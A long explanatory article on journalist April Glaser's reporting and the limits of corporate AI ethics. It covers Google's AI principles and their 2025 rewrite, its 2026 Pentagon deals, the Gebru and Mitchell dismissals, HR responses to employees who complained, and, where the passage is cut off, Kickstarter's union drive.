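# April Glaser on corporate AI ethics, self-regulation and worker power

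## April Glaser's career and how to read a reporter's views

April Glaser is an American technology journalist. She wrote for Wired, Recode, Slate and NBC News from the mid-2010s until about 2021, and then worked on internet policy at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which studies media and politics. Much of her reporting covers work inside large technology companies, including Google employees' objections to how the company behaved.

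Taken together, that reporting suggests a view of corporate power in which companies are poor judges of their own conduct and are hard on employees who point this out. In this view, workers get further when they act together, and someone outside the company needs the authority to overrule it. Glaser is not known to have stated this position as her own, so how much of it she holds is a separate question from whether the evidence supports it.

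### From radio campaigns to a labor beat

Glaser started out as a campaigner. Personal Democracy Forum's *April Glaser*, a biography from her Slate years, says she spent years at the Prometheus Radio Project, a nonprofit that helps communities set up radio stations. There she organized members of the public to speak at hearings on media ownership before the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of broadcasting and telecoms. She also campaigned for the Local Community Radio Act, which became law in January 2011 and made room on the FM dial for low-power local stations. Just Tech's *April Glaser*, a later profile, calls the act the largest expansion of community radio in US history and lists her as co-founder of a Nashville station.

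Glaser then joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, where she led grassroots outreach and strategy for the network neutrality campaign. Network neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, or charging them for faster delivery. The FCC adopted such rules in 2015 and repealed them in 2017. In both campaigns, Glaser asked the federal government for a binding rule that large incumbents (broadcasters in the first, internet providers in the second) did not want.

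She then moved into journalism, starting with a fellowship at Wired. Recode, a technology news site, later hired her to cover robots, drones and smart machines from September 19, 2016 (Roush, 2016, *Recode hires Glaser to cover robots and drones*). She told Roush that she was "truly fascinated" by the beat. By September 2018 she was at Slate, where she and Will Oremus hosted *If Then*, a weekly technology podcast. She covered labor and workplace culture, online hate groups and technology policy there, according to Broadcasting & Cable's *Glaser Joins NBC News' Tech Investigative Team*.

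She had made that move by November 17, 2020, when she spoke as an NBC News reporter at a symposium on algorithms that governments and companies use without real accountability. *April Glaser*, a biography from the symposium's organizer, the Centre for Investigative Journalism, also lists a 2020 journalist fellowship at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, so the fellowship overlapped with the NBC job. Her subjects at Harvard included new approaches to internet policy and the harm that data profiling and weak privacy protection do to particular communities, according to the Shorenstein Center's *April Glaser*. In March 2022, as a senior internet policy fellow, she discussed social media companies' handling of the war in Ukraine on KPFA, a Berkeley radio station.

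Her career after that is less well documented. Tech Policy Press' *April Glaser* lists the Harvard fellowship as her post but gives no date. Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of april glaser*, an index of episodes, lists a correspondent of that name at KVMR, a community station in Nevada County, California, from October 2024 to March 2026. This April Glaser covers electricity bills, snow loads on roofs and how homeless people escape wildfires, and in April 2025 she interviewed the writer of a critical book about Spotify. The job would suit someone who began in community radio, and she is probably the same person, but nothing in the index confirms it.

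### Google's ethics team, its principles and the labor board

Google's Ethical AI team, the best-known in-house ethics team, studied the harms of AI, including Google's. The computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led it together until Gebru's disputed departure in December 2020. The team worked in the tradition usually called AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as bias, surveillance and the abuse of workers. By 2019 the phrase "ethical AI" had spread well beyond research groups. HeraldNet's *Real or artificial?*, published that year, found companies using it for review committees, job titles and philanthropy, and asked how much substance lay behind the campaigns.

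AI principles are a company's published promises about how it will and will not use AI. Google published its principles on June 7, 2018, after months of employee protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees had signed a petition against the work and dozens had resigned. Google promised to avoid projects "likely to cause overall harm", including many kinds of weapons and surveillance.

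Principles like these are a form of self-regulation, meaning that a company sets and enforces its own rules and no outside body can compel it to follow them. The company can also rewrite them. On February 4, 2025, Google replaced its 2018 commitments with looser language that leaves room for military and surveillance uses, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, complained in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025).

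The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a US agency, is an outside body with a narrow remit. It runs union elections and hears charges of unfair labor practices, including retaliation, which means punishing an employee for complaining, organizing or publishing criticism. Anyone may file a charge, so a charge by itself is only an allegation. A regional office investigates it. If the office finds merit and the two sides do not settle, the office issues a complaint and a judge hears the case. The board can order the employer to reinstate a worker with back pay, but it cannot fine the employer.

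The law the board enforces protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions. An important gap for ethics teams is that it does not obviously protect a researcher who objects alone to a product's effects on the public.

### Three grades of evidence

A news reporter, unlike a columnist, is largely expected to keep opinions out of the copy. Reporters choose stories, but an editor assigns the beat, and much of the rest depends on the news. Glaser's output in the summer of 2019 gives a sense of how little choice that can leave. Slate's index, *Recently by April Glaser*, lists twenty pieces in the eight weeks from July 9 to September 3, or roughly one every three days. Two are about a hack at the bank Capital One and two about 8chan, a forum linked to several mass shootings. Coverage like this is unlikely to have been planned around a theory of corporate power.

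How critical other reporters were also matters when inferring Glaser's views from her stories. In June 2019 she and Oremus devoted an episode of their podcast to why technology coverage had become so much harsher. According to the summary on the episode page, Slate's *Why Tech Journalists Took Off Their Rose-Colored Glasses*, writers who once marveled at the new were now "holding power accountable". If most of the field had turned critical by then, one more critical story reveals little about its writer. Other reporters also covered Google's workers. *How Google's workers are pushing for a better Google* (Abril, 2021) opened with a data center technician who was suspended and lost pay after a Facebook post about a water bottle that Google would not replace.

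So it helps to sort the evidence by how directly it bears on what Glaser thinks:

1. **Her own words**, in columns, interviews and policy writing, where she asserts something and no source stands between her and the claim.
2. **Her choice of subjects and sources**, which shows what she thought worth a reader's time but leaves open what she concluded.
3. **The opinions of people she quotes**, which are evidence about those people.

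Headlines are hard to classify as either Glaser's own words or her choice of subject, because she writes the article but, at most publications, an editor writes the headline.

An article that Slate published on August 26, 2019, about Google's new limits on what employees could post on internal forums, contains all three. ArnoldIT's *Google* (2019), a blog post from the next day, reproduces some of its sentences. In one, Glaser writes that Google had encouraged employees to be unfiltered on those forums "as long as they were harnessing that energy to help Google succeed". This is a claim about motive, made in her own voice, that Google's famous openness was conditional on its usefulness to the company. In another, she mentions an office that harms some workers alongside moderation policies that harm some users. She allows that these "may be separate problems" but discusses them together in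 Google's case.

Her choice of subject is much weaker evidence of her views. She or her editor thought a dispute over speech inside Google deserved an article. But the new limits were already in the news that week, and a reporter with no view of Google might have written about them.

Glaser also quotes an internal Google memo about the billions of people who rely on the company for reliable information and the need to honor their trust. Nobody would attribute that sentiment to her because she printed it. The same rule has to hold when she quotes a dismissed engineer or a union organizer, though readers are more likely to forget it then.

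The grades are not always easy to tell apart. Earlier that month Glaser had written about Stanford students who were losing their enthusiasm for jobs at the big technology companies. In January 2020 the New York Times quoted her line that some students hoped "to use technical skills as an insurance policy against dystopia", in an article archived by News Sniffer as *'Techlash' Hits College Campuses*. Glaser was describing the students' hope in her own words. The Times next quotes Leslie Miley, a former engineering director at Google, who says that Google, Facebook and Twitter are out of line with the students' values. A hurried reader could easily attribute that view to Glaser too. She comes closer to giving her own opinion in a passage reposted by Low (2019) in *The Techlash Has Come To Stanford*, where her list of the industry's scandals includes selling software to "the agencies enforcing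 the harsh immigration agenda". The word "harsh" is her own judgment of immigration policy.

### Four ideas and the evidence for each

Glaser's coverage suggests that she doubts self-regulation, pays attention to retaliation, is interested in labor organizing, and supports outside rules. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

The evidence is strongest for Glaser's support of outside rules, and most of it dates from before she was a journalist. She spent years campaigning for a radio statute and then for network neutrality rules, so she presumably thinks some companies need binding law. A paid advocate argues her employer's case, but Glaser also helped found a station, which suggests conviction. However, the rules she campaigned for governed radio frequencies and broadband, so they aren't evidence of what she would want from an AI law, or whether she would want one.

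Her later work adds only a little. In October 2018 she and Oremus asked Senator Mark Warner what Congress could do to rein in the technology companies and why it had been so slow, and she ran the interview again in June 2019. Two Slate headlines from July 2019 played down the Federal Trade Commission's $5 billion fine of Facebook, one suggesting it might be a slap on the wrist. That could reflect a wish for tougher regulators or a low opinion of the existing ones, and the headlines alone are not enough to tell which.

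There is plenty of evidence of Glaser's views on labor organizing, but nearly all of it lies in her choice of subjects. In December 2018 she interviewed Nimo Omar, who was organizing mostly East African workers at Amazon warehouses around Minneapolis, and William Stolz, who worked in one. The podcast's list of its best 2018 interviews included one with a volunteer from the Tech Workers Coalition, which organizes across the industry. In May 2019 the historian Mar Hicks came on to discuss the industry's long aversion to unions. But labor was part of Glaser's beat. Going by their titles, only about four of the twenty pieces in that Slate index concern work or careers in the industry, about as many as concern online extremism. Executives also appeared on her podcast, including the head of a driverless car company and the privacy officer of the genetic testing firm 23andMe. Glaser is clearly interested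 in organizing, but it is harder to say whether she thinks it works.

Retaliation is similar, with the added difficulty that the word usually comes from the people involved. In September 2019 Glaser reported that Kickstarter, a crowdfunding company, had fired Taylor Moore, an employee active in its union drive. Gizmodo's *Kickstarter's Sleazy Union-Busting Campaign*, which credited her with the news, attributed the charge of retaliation to a letter from the remaining organizers. Redwine, another recently dismissed employee, had filed an unfair labor practice charge alleging that Kickstarter made her severance pay depend on an unlawfully broad promise not to disparage the company. Glaser later investigated for NBC News how Google steered employees who complained of racism or sexism toward counseling and medical leave. Both stories show that she thought the treatment of critics was worth investigating,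 but they don't establish what she concluded about it.

The remaining idea, doubt about self-regulation, is the most relevant to AI but has the least direct support. Her remark about the condition on Google's openness, which is in her own words, implies that the freedoms a company grants last only as long as they suit it. Several headlines from the same summer suggest similar doubt, including a question about why Facebook users should wait for the company to tell them how to turn off facial recognition. All of this concerns employee speech and privacy. Glaser has made no known statement about AI ethics teams, or about the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety, a rival tradition that focuses more on severe harm from highly capable or uncontrolled systems. Readers who find a position on either in her work are inferring it from what she chose to report.

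## What company ethics teams and voluntary principles can check

When a company regulates itself, its own managers write the rules, interpret them in particular cases, and decide whether to stop a product or contract that may break them. They also decide whether the employee who raised the problem keeps their job. At Google, executives who are also responsible for revenue make the final decision on all of these matters.

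Money affects each decision differently. The people who write a rule know which lines of business it would close off. Hard questions about how to interpret the rule tend to come up when a customer is already involved. Stopping a contract costs the company income immediately, while the harm it prevents may be distant and affect strangers. An employee who can be fired for objecting has a reason to object less, even if nobody threatens them. Executives can still decide against the company's interest, and Google's executives sometimes have.

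### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

About 4,000 Google employees signed the petition against Project Maven, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, and Google let the contract expire. The contract was worth only a few million dollars, so Google gave up little revenue. The drone work continued under Palantir, a data analysis company.

Google then announced principles that it called "concrete standards that will actively govern our research". They set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people. Google also listed four kinds of AI it would not build: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. It would still work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment,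 veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. CBS News pointed out in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, did not specify how the company would be held accountable for keeping these commitments.

Google kept most of the power to interpret its principles. Where a technology posed a material risk of harm, the company would proceed only "where we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". The weapons clause covered technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. Kelleher noted at the time that it was unclear which weapons this meant. The clause might not have ruled out Maven, because software that picks out objects in drone footage doesn't injure anyone by itself, and whether it directly facilitates injury depends on what the people watching the footage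 do next.

An early test of Google's principles is hard to interpret. Some months after publishing them, Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It cited possible conflicts with the principles and government certifications it lacked. Poulson (2020), in *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, argued that Amazon or Microsoft was almost certain to win anyway, and that Google was mostly sparing itself an embarrassing loss. If so, Google gave up very little by following the principles.

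### The 2020 contracts report

Jack Poulson, a research scientist, left Google in 2018 in protest at its work on a search engine for China. He went on to run Tech Inquiry, a nonprofit that published his study of federal contracts on July 7, 2020. Glaser reported for NBC News that month that Poulson had found thousands of little-known deals between technology companies and military and law enforcement agencies, many of them subcontracts.

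Subcontracting keeps a technology company's name out of public records. The agency signs with a prime contractor, which then buys software or engineering from the technology company. The public record lists the prime contractor and a short description of the work. Google worked on Maven through the contractor ECS Federal, and Poulson explained in Marketplace's *Contracts between Big Tech and the military can fly under the radar* (2020) that the procurement records do not mention Google. Employees cannot petition against a contract they do not know about. According to Poulson, as reported in Smith's *New report alleges deep co-operation between Microsoft, Google, Amazon and US military* (2020), the public learned of Google's Maven contract only through employee whistleblowing and investigative journalism.

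Engineers may not know where the code they wrote ended up, whether or not their company meant to hide it. Breaking Defense's *Silicon Valley Giants — Not Start-Ups — Dominate DoD Tech $$* described how defense contractors have commercial software redesigned for uses its developers may never have intended. Poulson told Marketplace that companies obscure such work on purpose. Breaking Defense gave a more practical explanation, that selling to the Pentagon takes years of expertise and subcontracting lets firms without it sell there.

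Poulson counted the subcontracts by searching descriptions of federal awards since the start of 2016 for company and product names. He threw out false matches by hand and estimated how much of each award reached the company. He kept 6,860 subcontracts for Microsoft, 477 for Amazon and 384 for Google.

These totals are a poor guide to whether Google broke a principle. The period starts more than two years before the principles existed, and a few of the awards he kept only mention the company. Many of the awards are probably for ordinary office software. Of Microsoft's subcontracts, 6,417 had nothing to do with cloud services, and the search terms included "windows licenses". Google entered the top 500 FBI contractors by supplying a government edition of its office apps, which none of the four exclusions obviously covers.

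The data can also miss the most contentious work. Poulson's search term for Google was "google", so the search could not have found Maven, the contract that started the argument. According to a report that Common Dreams summarized, many of the largest known technology contracts are missing from public procurement databases because the contracts are classified.

Poulson concluded that Google was supporting the Pentagon's cloud and cybersecurity "while avoiding direct contributions to weapons systems", which is roughly what the company had promised. He wrote the study partly to rebut generals and executives who had accused Google of deserting the military. Google spokesperson Ted Ladd told NBC News that the company remained committed to government projects consistent with its AI principles. Ladd may well have been right, but an outsider would have needed the contracts to check, and Poulson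 found that the government was slow to release them and redacted them heavily.

Glaser is not known to have concluded that Google broke its word, and Poulson's data would not have been enough to establish it.

### The 2025 rewrite and the Pentagon deals of 2026

Google removed the weapons and surveillance exclusions in February 2025, a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted. In *Responsible AI*, Google argued that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should win. It concluded that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together, including on national security.

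Google kept its commitment to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and its test of whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. In 2018 that test came with a list of things Google would not build. The list was now gone, so a weapons project could in principle pass the test if Google judged the benefits large enough.

Donig argued in *A Vanishing Act* that principles a company can overturn overnight by deleting a web page were never constraints. This seems too strong, because Google would have had little reason to delete a promise that ruled out nothing it wanted to do. But Google did drop the promise around when keeping it became expensive.

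On April 27, 2026, more than 580 Google employees urged Pichai to refuse classified military work. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), they wrote that the AI systems they worked on "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". The next day, Google confirmed a deal that lets the Pentagon use Gemini, its main family of AI models, on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

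Under Google's contract with the Pentagon, Gemini "is not intended for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons that humans do not properly oversee, and the Pentagon should not use it for either. However, Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions and must help adjust its safety settings on request, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Google also cannot see what anyone asks the models, because the classified networks are cut off from the public internet. This arrangement is weaker than self-regulation because the Pentagon now interprets the limits, and Google has no contractual power to stop a lawful use it dislikes.

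Other companies may have obtained better terms. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, quoted Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group, who thought OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, guaranteed against some kinds of domestic surveillance. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* drew on more than 400 pages that the outlet had sued to obtain. The Google papers among them contain no section on oversight, but the government had not yet released the papers for Google's classified work, which may include one.

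Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, its spokesperson repeated that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google could also point to its competitors, since the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks on May 1 with seven companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026), or eight, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

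The AI company Anthropic had refused to let its models onto those networks without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. In March the defense secretary designated the company a supply chain risk and barred the government from using its services, but a federal judge later overturned the decision. Anthropic's refusal is evidence that a company can keep a voluntary limit under heavy pressure. Google could also see from the case that refusing might cost far more than the few million dollars it gave up with Maven.

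Objectors inside Google could take their concerns only to the executives who wanted the deal. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, spent two months trying to prevent it. His *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes a lunch with Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior AI executives, a message to the chief executive, and a proposed framework that nobody evaluated. After the signing, by Turner's account, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis insisted that the AI principles "haven't changed". That could be true of the 2025 text, from which the weapons clause had already been removed.

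Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on routing power through electricity grids, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she said she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people.

### The dispute over Gebru's paper

Google's Ethical AI team could advise and publish, but it could not stop a product. A colleague said in Bloomberg's 2021 article *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* that the team existed because Mitchell had pushed for it. Google took some of its suggestions and resisted others. When the team wanted to study whether the self-driving cars of Waymo, a sister company, detected pedestrians of all skin tones equally well, Google's lawyers asked the researchers to speak to Waymo first. The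 meetings went on for months. Waymo explained that it wanted any conclusions to be "reliable, meaningful and accurate".

When persuasion failed, Gebru told Bloomberg, the team would sometimes "get papers out externally" and use the attention to bring about change inside the company. Google reviews papers before publication, so an executive who can block a paper can also take away the team's best means of influence.

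*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper in dispute, surveyed the risks of large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it. One concern was that models trained on prejudiced writing would repeat the prejudice. The paper repeatedly mentioned BERT, a Google model behind many US search results. In November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the names of the Google authors. Gebru refused by email and set conditions, writing that she would find a suitable last day at the company if Google could not meet them. On December 2 Kacholia replied that Google could not meet the conditions and was accepting Gebru's resignation, effective immediately.

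Google says Gebru resigned, because she had offered to leave if it rejected her terms. Dean, then head of Google AI, also defended the decision on the paper. He wrote that the paper ignored too much relevant research, including work at Google and elsewhere on reducing bias in language models, and that the authors had not given Google the usual time to review it before submitting it to a conference.

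Gebru says that she never offered her resignation and that Google fired her. Her co-authors said they had shown the paper to others at Google, and several researchers said the company enforced the deadline unevenly. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that the paper had 128 citations and that she had sought comments from people who build such models and people likely to disagree with her. She said she never learned who had judged the paper or how.

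Dean's criticism could be correct, since a survey that leaves out work on fixing a problem is incomplete. But a reviewer who finds a gap normally asks the authors to fill it. Gebru says she wrote six pages responding to the feedback she could gather and asked what to change, and Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm that the paper had been withdrawn or the names removed. If that is accurate, it is hard to see the exchange as quality control. This is only Gebru's account, though, and Google declined to comment on the interview.

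Whether she resigned depends on how one reads an email that set conditions but named no date. Google decided what to do about the paper and the conditions, and it chose the date she left.

Google fired Mitchell on February 19, 2021. It said that an investigation had found violations of its code of conduct and security policies, and that she had removed "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees" from its networks. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) gives Mitchell's account that Google locked her out after she used software to search emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Her union, the Alphabet Workers Union, had raised concerns about retaliation when Google first suspended her access.

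The two accounts overlap on what Mitchell did but differ on why it mattered. Rules against taking colleagues' private data are common, and Google might have dismissed anyone for breaking them. But Mitchell was looking for evidence against Google, and Google both investigated her and decided the penalty.

The day before, Google had put the Ethical AI team and several other fairness groups under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering. Kacholia no longer supervised them. Croak said she wanted more diplomatic conversations in a polarized field. According to Fortune, she would report to Dean, who had defended Gebru's removal. Dean apologized for the effect of Gebru's departure on the team but stood by his criticisms of the paper.

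### Testing the inference

Known cases of in-house ethics work overrepresent failures, because a dispute that ends in two dismissals gets international coverage and an accepted suggestion gets none. They therefore can't establish that all such work is for show. Gebru said that other teams at Google inundated hers with requests and that senior people in its cloud division were very supportive. She also doubted that the paper alone explained her removal, so her case is an imperfect test of whether companies suppress unwelcome research.

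In-house researchers also published a great deal. Google told Bloomberg in 2021 that it had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and had produced more than 200 publications in the previous year. That total is weak evidence of independence, because it doesn't show how many of the papers criticized something Google was selling. *Stochastic Parrots* criticized large language models and still came out in 2021. Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote it, worked at the University of Washington, where Google had no authority over her.

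The protest deserves the credit for the end of the Maven contract. The Ethical AI team already existed, but accounts of the decision attribute it to the petition and the resignations, and none gives the team a role. Gebru did not start at Google until September 2018, three months after the company published the principles. Protest is not a dependable check either. The 2026 letter gathered about a thousand signatures, but Google kept the contract.

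The best evidence for in-house review comes from February 2026, when Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology to command drone swarms by voice, although it had advanced in the competition. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but The Next Web reported that records reviewed by Bloomberg show the decision followed an internal ethics review. If the review was the real reason, Google's reviewers stopped its work on a weapons project a year after the company deleted its promise not to build weapons.

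Google agreed to the classified Gemini deal about two months later. It may have treated the two cases differently because both versions of its principles distinguish between building a custom product and supplying a general-purpose tool. That distinction makes some sense for a reviewer, who can see what a drone controller is for, but it helps much less with a model that the Pentagon can use for any lawful purpose on a network Google cannot see.

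Gebru wanted more research done outside companies, outside oversight of the companies themselves, and labor and whistleblower protections for the ethics researchers who stay. She told MIT Technology Review that without protection, these researchers risk doing what Mitchell called "fig leaf" work, which covers a problem and changes nothing. She did not conclude from her own case that companies should have no ethics researchers. Glaser's reporting suggests a similar view.

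## How employees who complained were treated, and what organizing changed

An ethics researcher who objects to a product answers to the same managers and human resources department as any other employee with a complaint. Glaser's two main investigations of Google's workplace, both for NBC News, covered race and sex discrimination. Few of the people in these stories worked on AI, but the stories are the closest her reporting comes to showing how Google handled internal critics.

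### The cuts to diversity programs

In May 2020 Glaser reported that Google had cut back its diversity programs, and that employees believed it had done so to avoid a backlash from conservatives. The main example was Sojourn, a training course on racial injustice and bias. According to The Next Web's *Employees say Google cut diversity programs to make conservatives happy* (2020), seven current and former employees from a range of teams, speaking anonymously, each gave her this explanation separately. They also described other courses that Google had dropped, and diversity team jobs it had outsourced or left unfilled.

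Google confirmed that it had cut Sojourn in 2018, saying that a course about American racism was too hard to offer around the world. But it called any suggestion that it had reduced its diversity efforts "false", as Thubron reported in *Google denies its diversity programs are shuttering to appease conservatives*. These statements could both be true if other programs grew in the meantime. Glaser pointed out in her story that Google and most of its employees are in the United States. This is one of the few places where she answers the company in her own voice. Her point weakens Google's explanation, since a course can be worth running in one country, but it doesn't show why Google cut Sojourn.

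The employees could see that a course had stopped and that colleagues had moved to other work, but few were in a position to know why. One source familiar with the diversity programs told Glaser that Google did not want to look anti-conservative or invite lawsuits from right-wing white employees. This source was better placed to know than most, but the claim is much weaker evidence than an internal memo or an executive's admission would be.

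Google had reason to worry about such lawsuits. In 2017 it had fired James Damore, an engineer whose memo attributed the shortage of women in technology partly to biology, and Damore had sued it for discriminating against white conservative men. The case was well known at Google. The seven employees may therefore each have inferred the motive from these public facts, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

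Ten House Democrats wrote to Pichai about the story within a week. The Next Web's *Democrats demand answers from Google on diversity training cuts* (2020) reports that they asked where Google gave additional bias training to staff working on AI. *What exactly is Google doing to fight racism?* (Pressman, 2020) reports that Pichai pledged in June to increase Black representation in Google's senior ranks. The police murder of George Floyd had set off worldwide protests by then, so Glaser's story probably had little to do with the pledge. A year later, a group of senators suggested that Google had not kept its promises on racial justice. They called for outside experts to look for discrimination in the company and its tools, KPBS (2021) reported.

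### Therapy and medical leave

Glaser's second investigation appeared in March 2021. At least ten current and former employees said HR had treated them badly after they complained, according to TheGrio's *Google employees who filed racism complaints told to seek therapy* (2021). Some had complained about racist remarks or sexual advances, and others about retaliation. IT Pro's *Google under fire for 'problematic' response to employee racism complaints* reports that HR told all ten to take mental health leave, but other accounts mention a mixture of leave and counseling, so the number told to take leave is uncertain.

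Benjamin Cruz's case is the most detailed. Cruz, who uses they/them pronouns, is a Mexican American who worked as an instructional designer in Google's cloud division. In 2019 a colleague told Cruz that their skin was much darker than she had expected. Cruz reported the remark to HR, which told them to "assume good intent". Cruz asked HR to look into it further. By Cruz's account, their work then "started getting pushed out from under me", and HR recommended medical leave followed by a new role. After the leave, Cruz applied for other jobs at Google, got none of them, and quit.

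Most of these steps could have an innocent explanation. Many employees would welcome medical leave, and companies often turn down internal applicants. It is harder to explain why HR would suggest a new role for the person who complained and, as far as Cruz knew, do nothing about the colleague. Barry Stanton, a British employment lawyer, told IT Pro that HR should normally investigate first and ask the complainant what they want in the meantime. Stanton also thought that referring a highly stressed employee to an assistance program could be appropriate. A referral is therefore poor evidence of mistreatment unless it replaced an investigation.

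Verdict reported that Google declined to comment on Cruz's case. Google spokesperson Jennifer Rodstrom said the company investigated all concerns "rigorously" and took firm action against employees who broke its policies. Cruz seems to have seen no sign of either after complaining.

Gebru told Glaser that HR had sent her therapy resources too, after it received messages of hers about how Google treated women. She replied that she already had a therapist, friends and hobbies, and that none of this would change a hostile workplace. After Google ended her employment, it held a forum for staff to discuss racism. One employee who attended said a therapist kept repeating people's remarks back to them, and that "their real concerns were dismissed as feelings". If HR worked the same way, it could treat a complaint about the company as a question about the complainant's health, and close it without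 finding out whether the complaint was true.

Claire Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, had described something similar in April 2019. She had helped organize a walkout in November 2018, when about 20,000 Google employees protested the company's handling of sexual harassment. In an internal letter that Kowitt obtained for *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts* (2019), Stapleton wrote that two months after the walkout she learned she would be demoted and lose half the people who reported to her. After she complained to HR and a vice president, she wrote, her manager began to ignore her, other people got her work, and she was told to go on medical leave "even though I'm not sick".

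Stapleton then hired a lawyer. She said management investigated and reversed the demotion only after the lawyer contacted Google. Google denied any retaliation and said that it regularly reassigned employees as the business changed. Those business changes may explain why Google planned the demotion, but not why it reversed it. Stapleton later wrote in *Is joining a union Googley?*, published in her newsletter Tech Support, that Google pushed her out within months anyway.

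Meredith Whittaker, who co-wrote the same letter, had helped found the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. In April 2019 Google disbanded a new AI ethics council after employees objected to one of its members, the president of a conservative think tank. Whittaker wrote in the letter that Google then told her she could stay at the company only if she gave up her work on AI ethics, both there and at the institute.

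### What such accounts can prove

Stapleton's letter came almost two years before Glaser's story, so the story cannot have given her the idea of medical leave. Others came forward afterward, including William Fitzgerald, a former communications manager. Business Insider reporter Coulter wrote that, by Fitzgerald's account, HR had offered him mental health leave when he questioned management. Together these accounts make it very likely that Google's HR sometimes responded to complaints with counseling or leave, and did so in more than one division.

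The accounts are much weaker evidence of how often HR suggested leave to employees who complained. Fitzgerald spoke up because he had read a story that matched his own experience, and an employee whom HR had helped would have had no particular reason to. One of Glaser's anonymous sources could think of ten people who had gone on leave in the past year because of how Google treated them, but some of those ten may have been among her other sources. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 135,000 employees, so ten or twenty cases could be rare mistakes or a small part of something routine. Finding out would require comparing how often HR suggested leave to people who complained and to people who did not, using records that Google has.

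Anonymity is a smaller problem because Glaser knew who her sources were, and an employee who expects retaliation has a good reason to withhold their name. But readers cannot judge whether an unnamed source has a grudge or was close enough to the events to know what happened.

The employer's motive is the hardest thing to establish. Cruz said that the recommendation of leave "was like an automatic process", which sounds more like habit than revenge. If HR offers leave to anyone who seems upset, everything that happened to Cruz could have happened without anyone intending to punish them. The effect on Cruz would be the same, but a legal claim of retaliation generally depends on why the employer acted.

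### April Curley's lawsuit

Google hired April Curley in 2014 to recruit students and fired her in 2020. She said managers had retaliated against her for criticizing its hiring practices, such as screening out résumés from colleges that recruiters did not recognize, according to HRreview's *Google HR advised “mental health leave” for staff*. She too said that Google had encouraged her to take leave or use therapy. In March 2022 she sued, claiming that Google steered Black employees into low-level, badly paid jobs, Nayak (2022) reported in *Not ‘Googly’ enough*. Other former employees joined her, and the case became a class action.

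Google agreed to pay $50 million, and a federal court gave final approval in May 2026. The class had more than 4,000 members in California and New York, according to Courthouse News' *Black Google workers one step closer to $50 million settlement* (2025), so the average payment is at most about $12,500 before any legal fees. Google must check salaries for unexplained racial disparities, publish pay ranges, and investigate concerns about pay and promotion for three years. It also agreed to pause mandatory arbitration, which sends employment disputes to private hearings instead of court. But the settlement guarantees that pause only until August 2026, three months after the approval, according to Ben Crump Law's *Ben Crump Announces $50 Million Settlement With Google Over Alleged Racial Disparities* (2026).

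Google admitted no liability and, as Newsday reported, strongly disagreed that it had treated anyone improperly. The settlement therefore leaves open whether Google fired Curley for speaking out. It took four years and a team of lawyers, but it committed Google to duties that the company could not drop by editing a web page, which no internal complaint in Glaser's stories achieved.

### Kickstarter's union

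Glaser's best-documented labor story is about the union drive at Kickstarter, a crowdfunding company that had about 150 employees in 2019. The drive followed a dispute over a satirical comic, *Always Punch Nazis*, which the right-wing site Breitbart had attacked Kickstarter for hosting. Several employees told Glaser that the team responsible for the site's rules decided to leave the comic up and that management overruled the team. According to InsideHook's (2019) summary of her Slate report, the union drive became public in March 2019. In May the chief executive, Aziz Hasan, told staff that Kickstarter would not recognize a union voluntarily but would respect the result of a secret vote.

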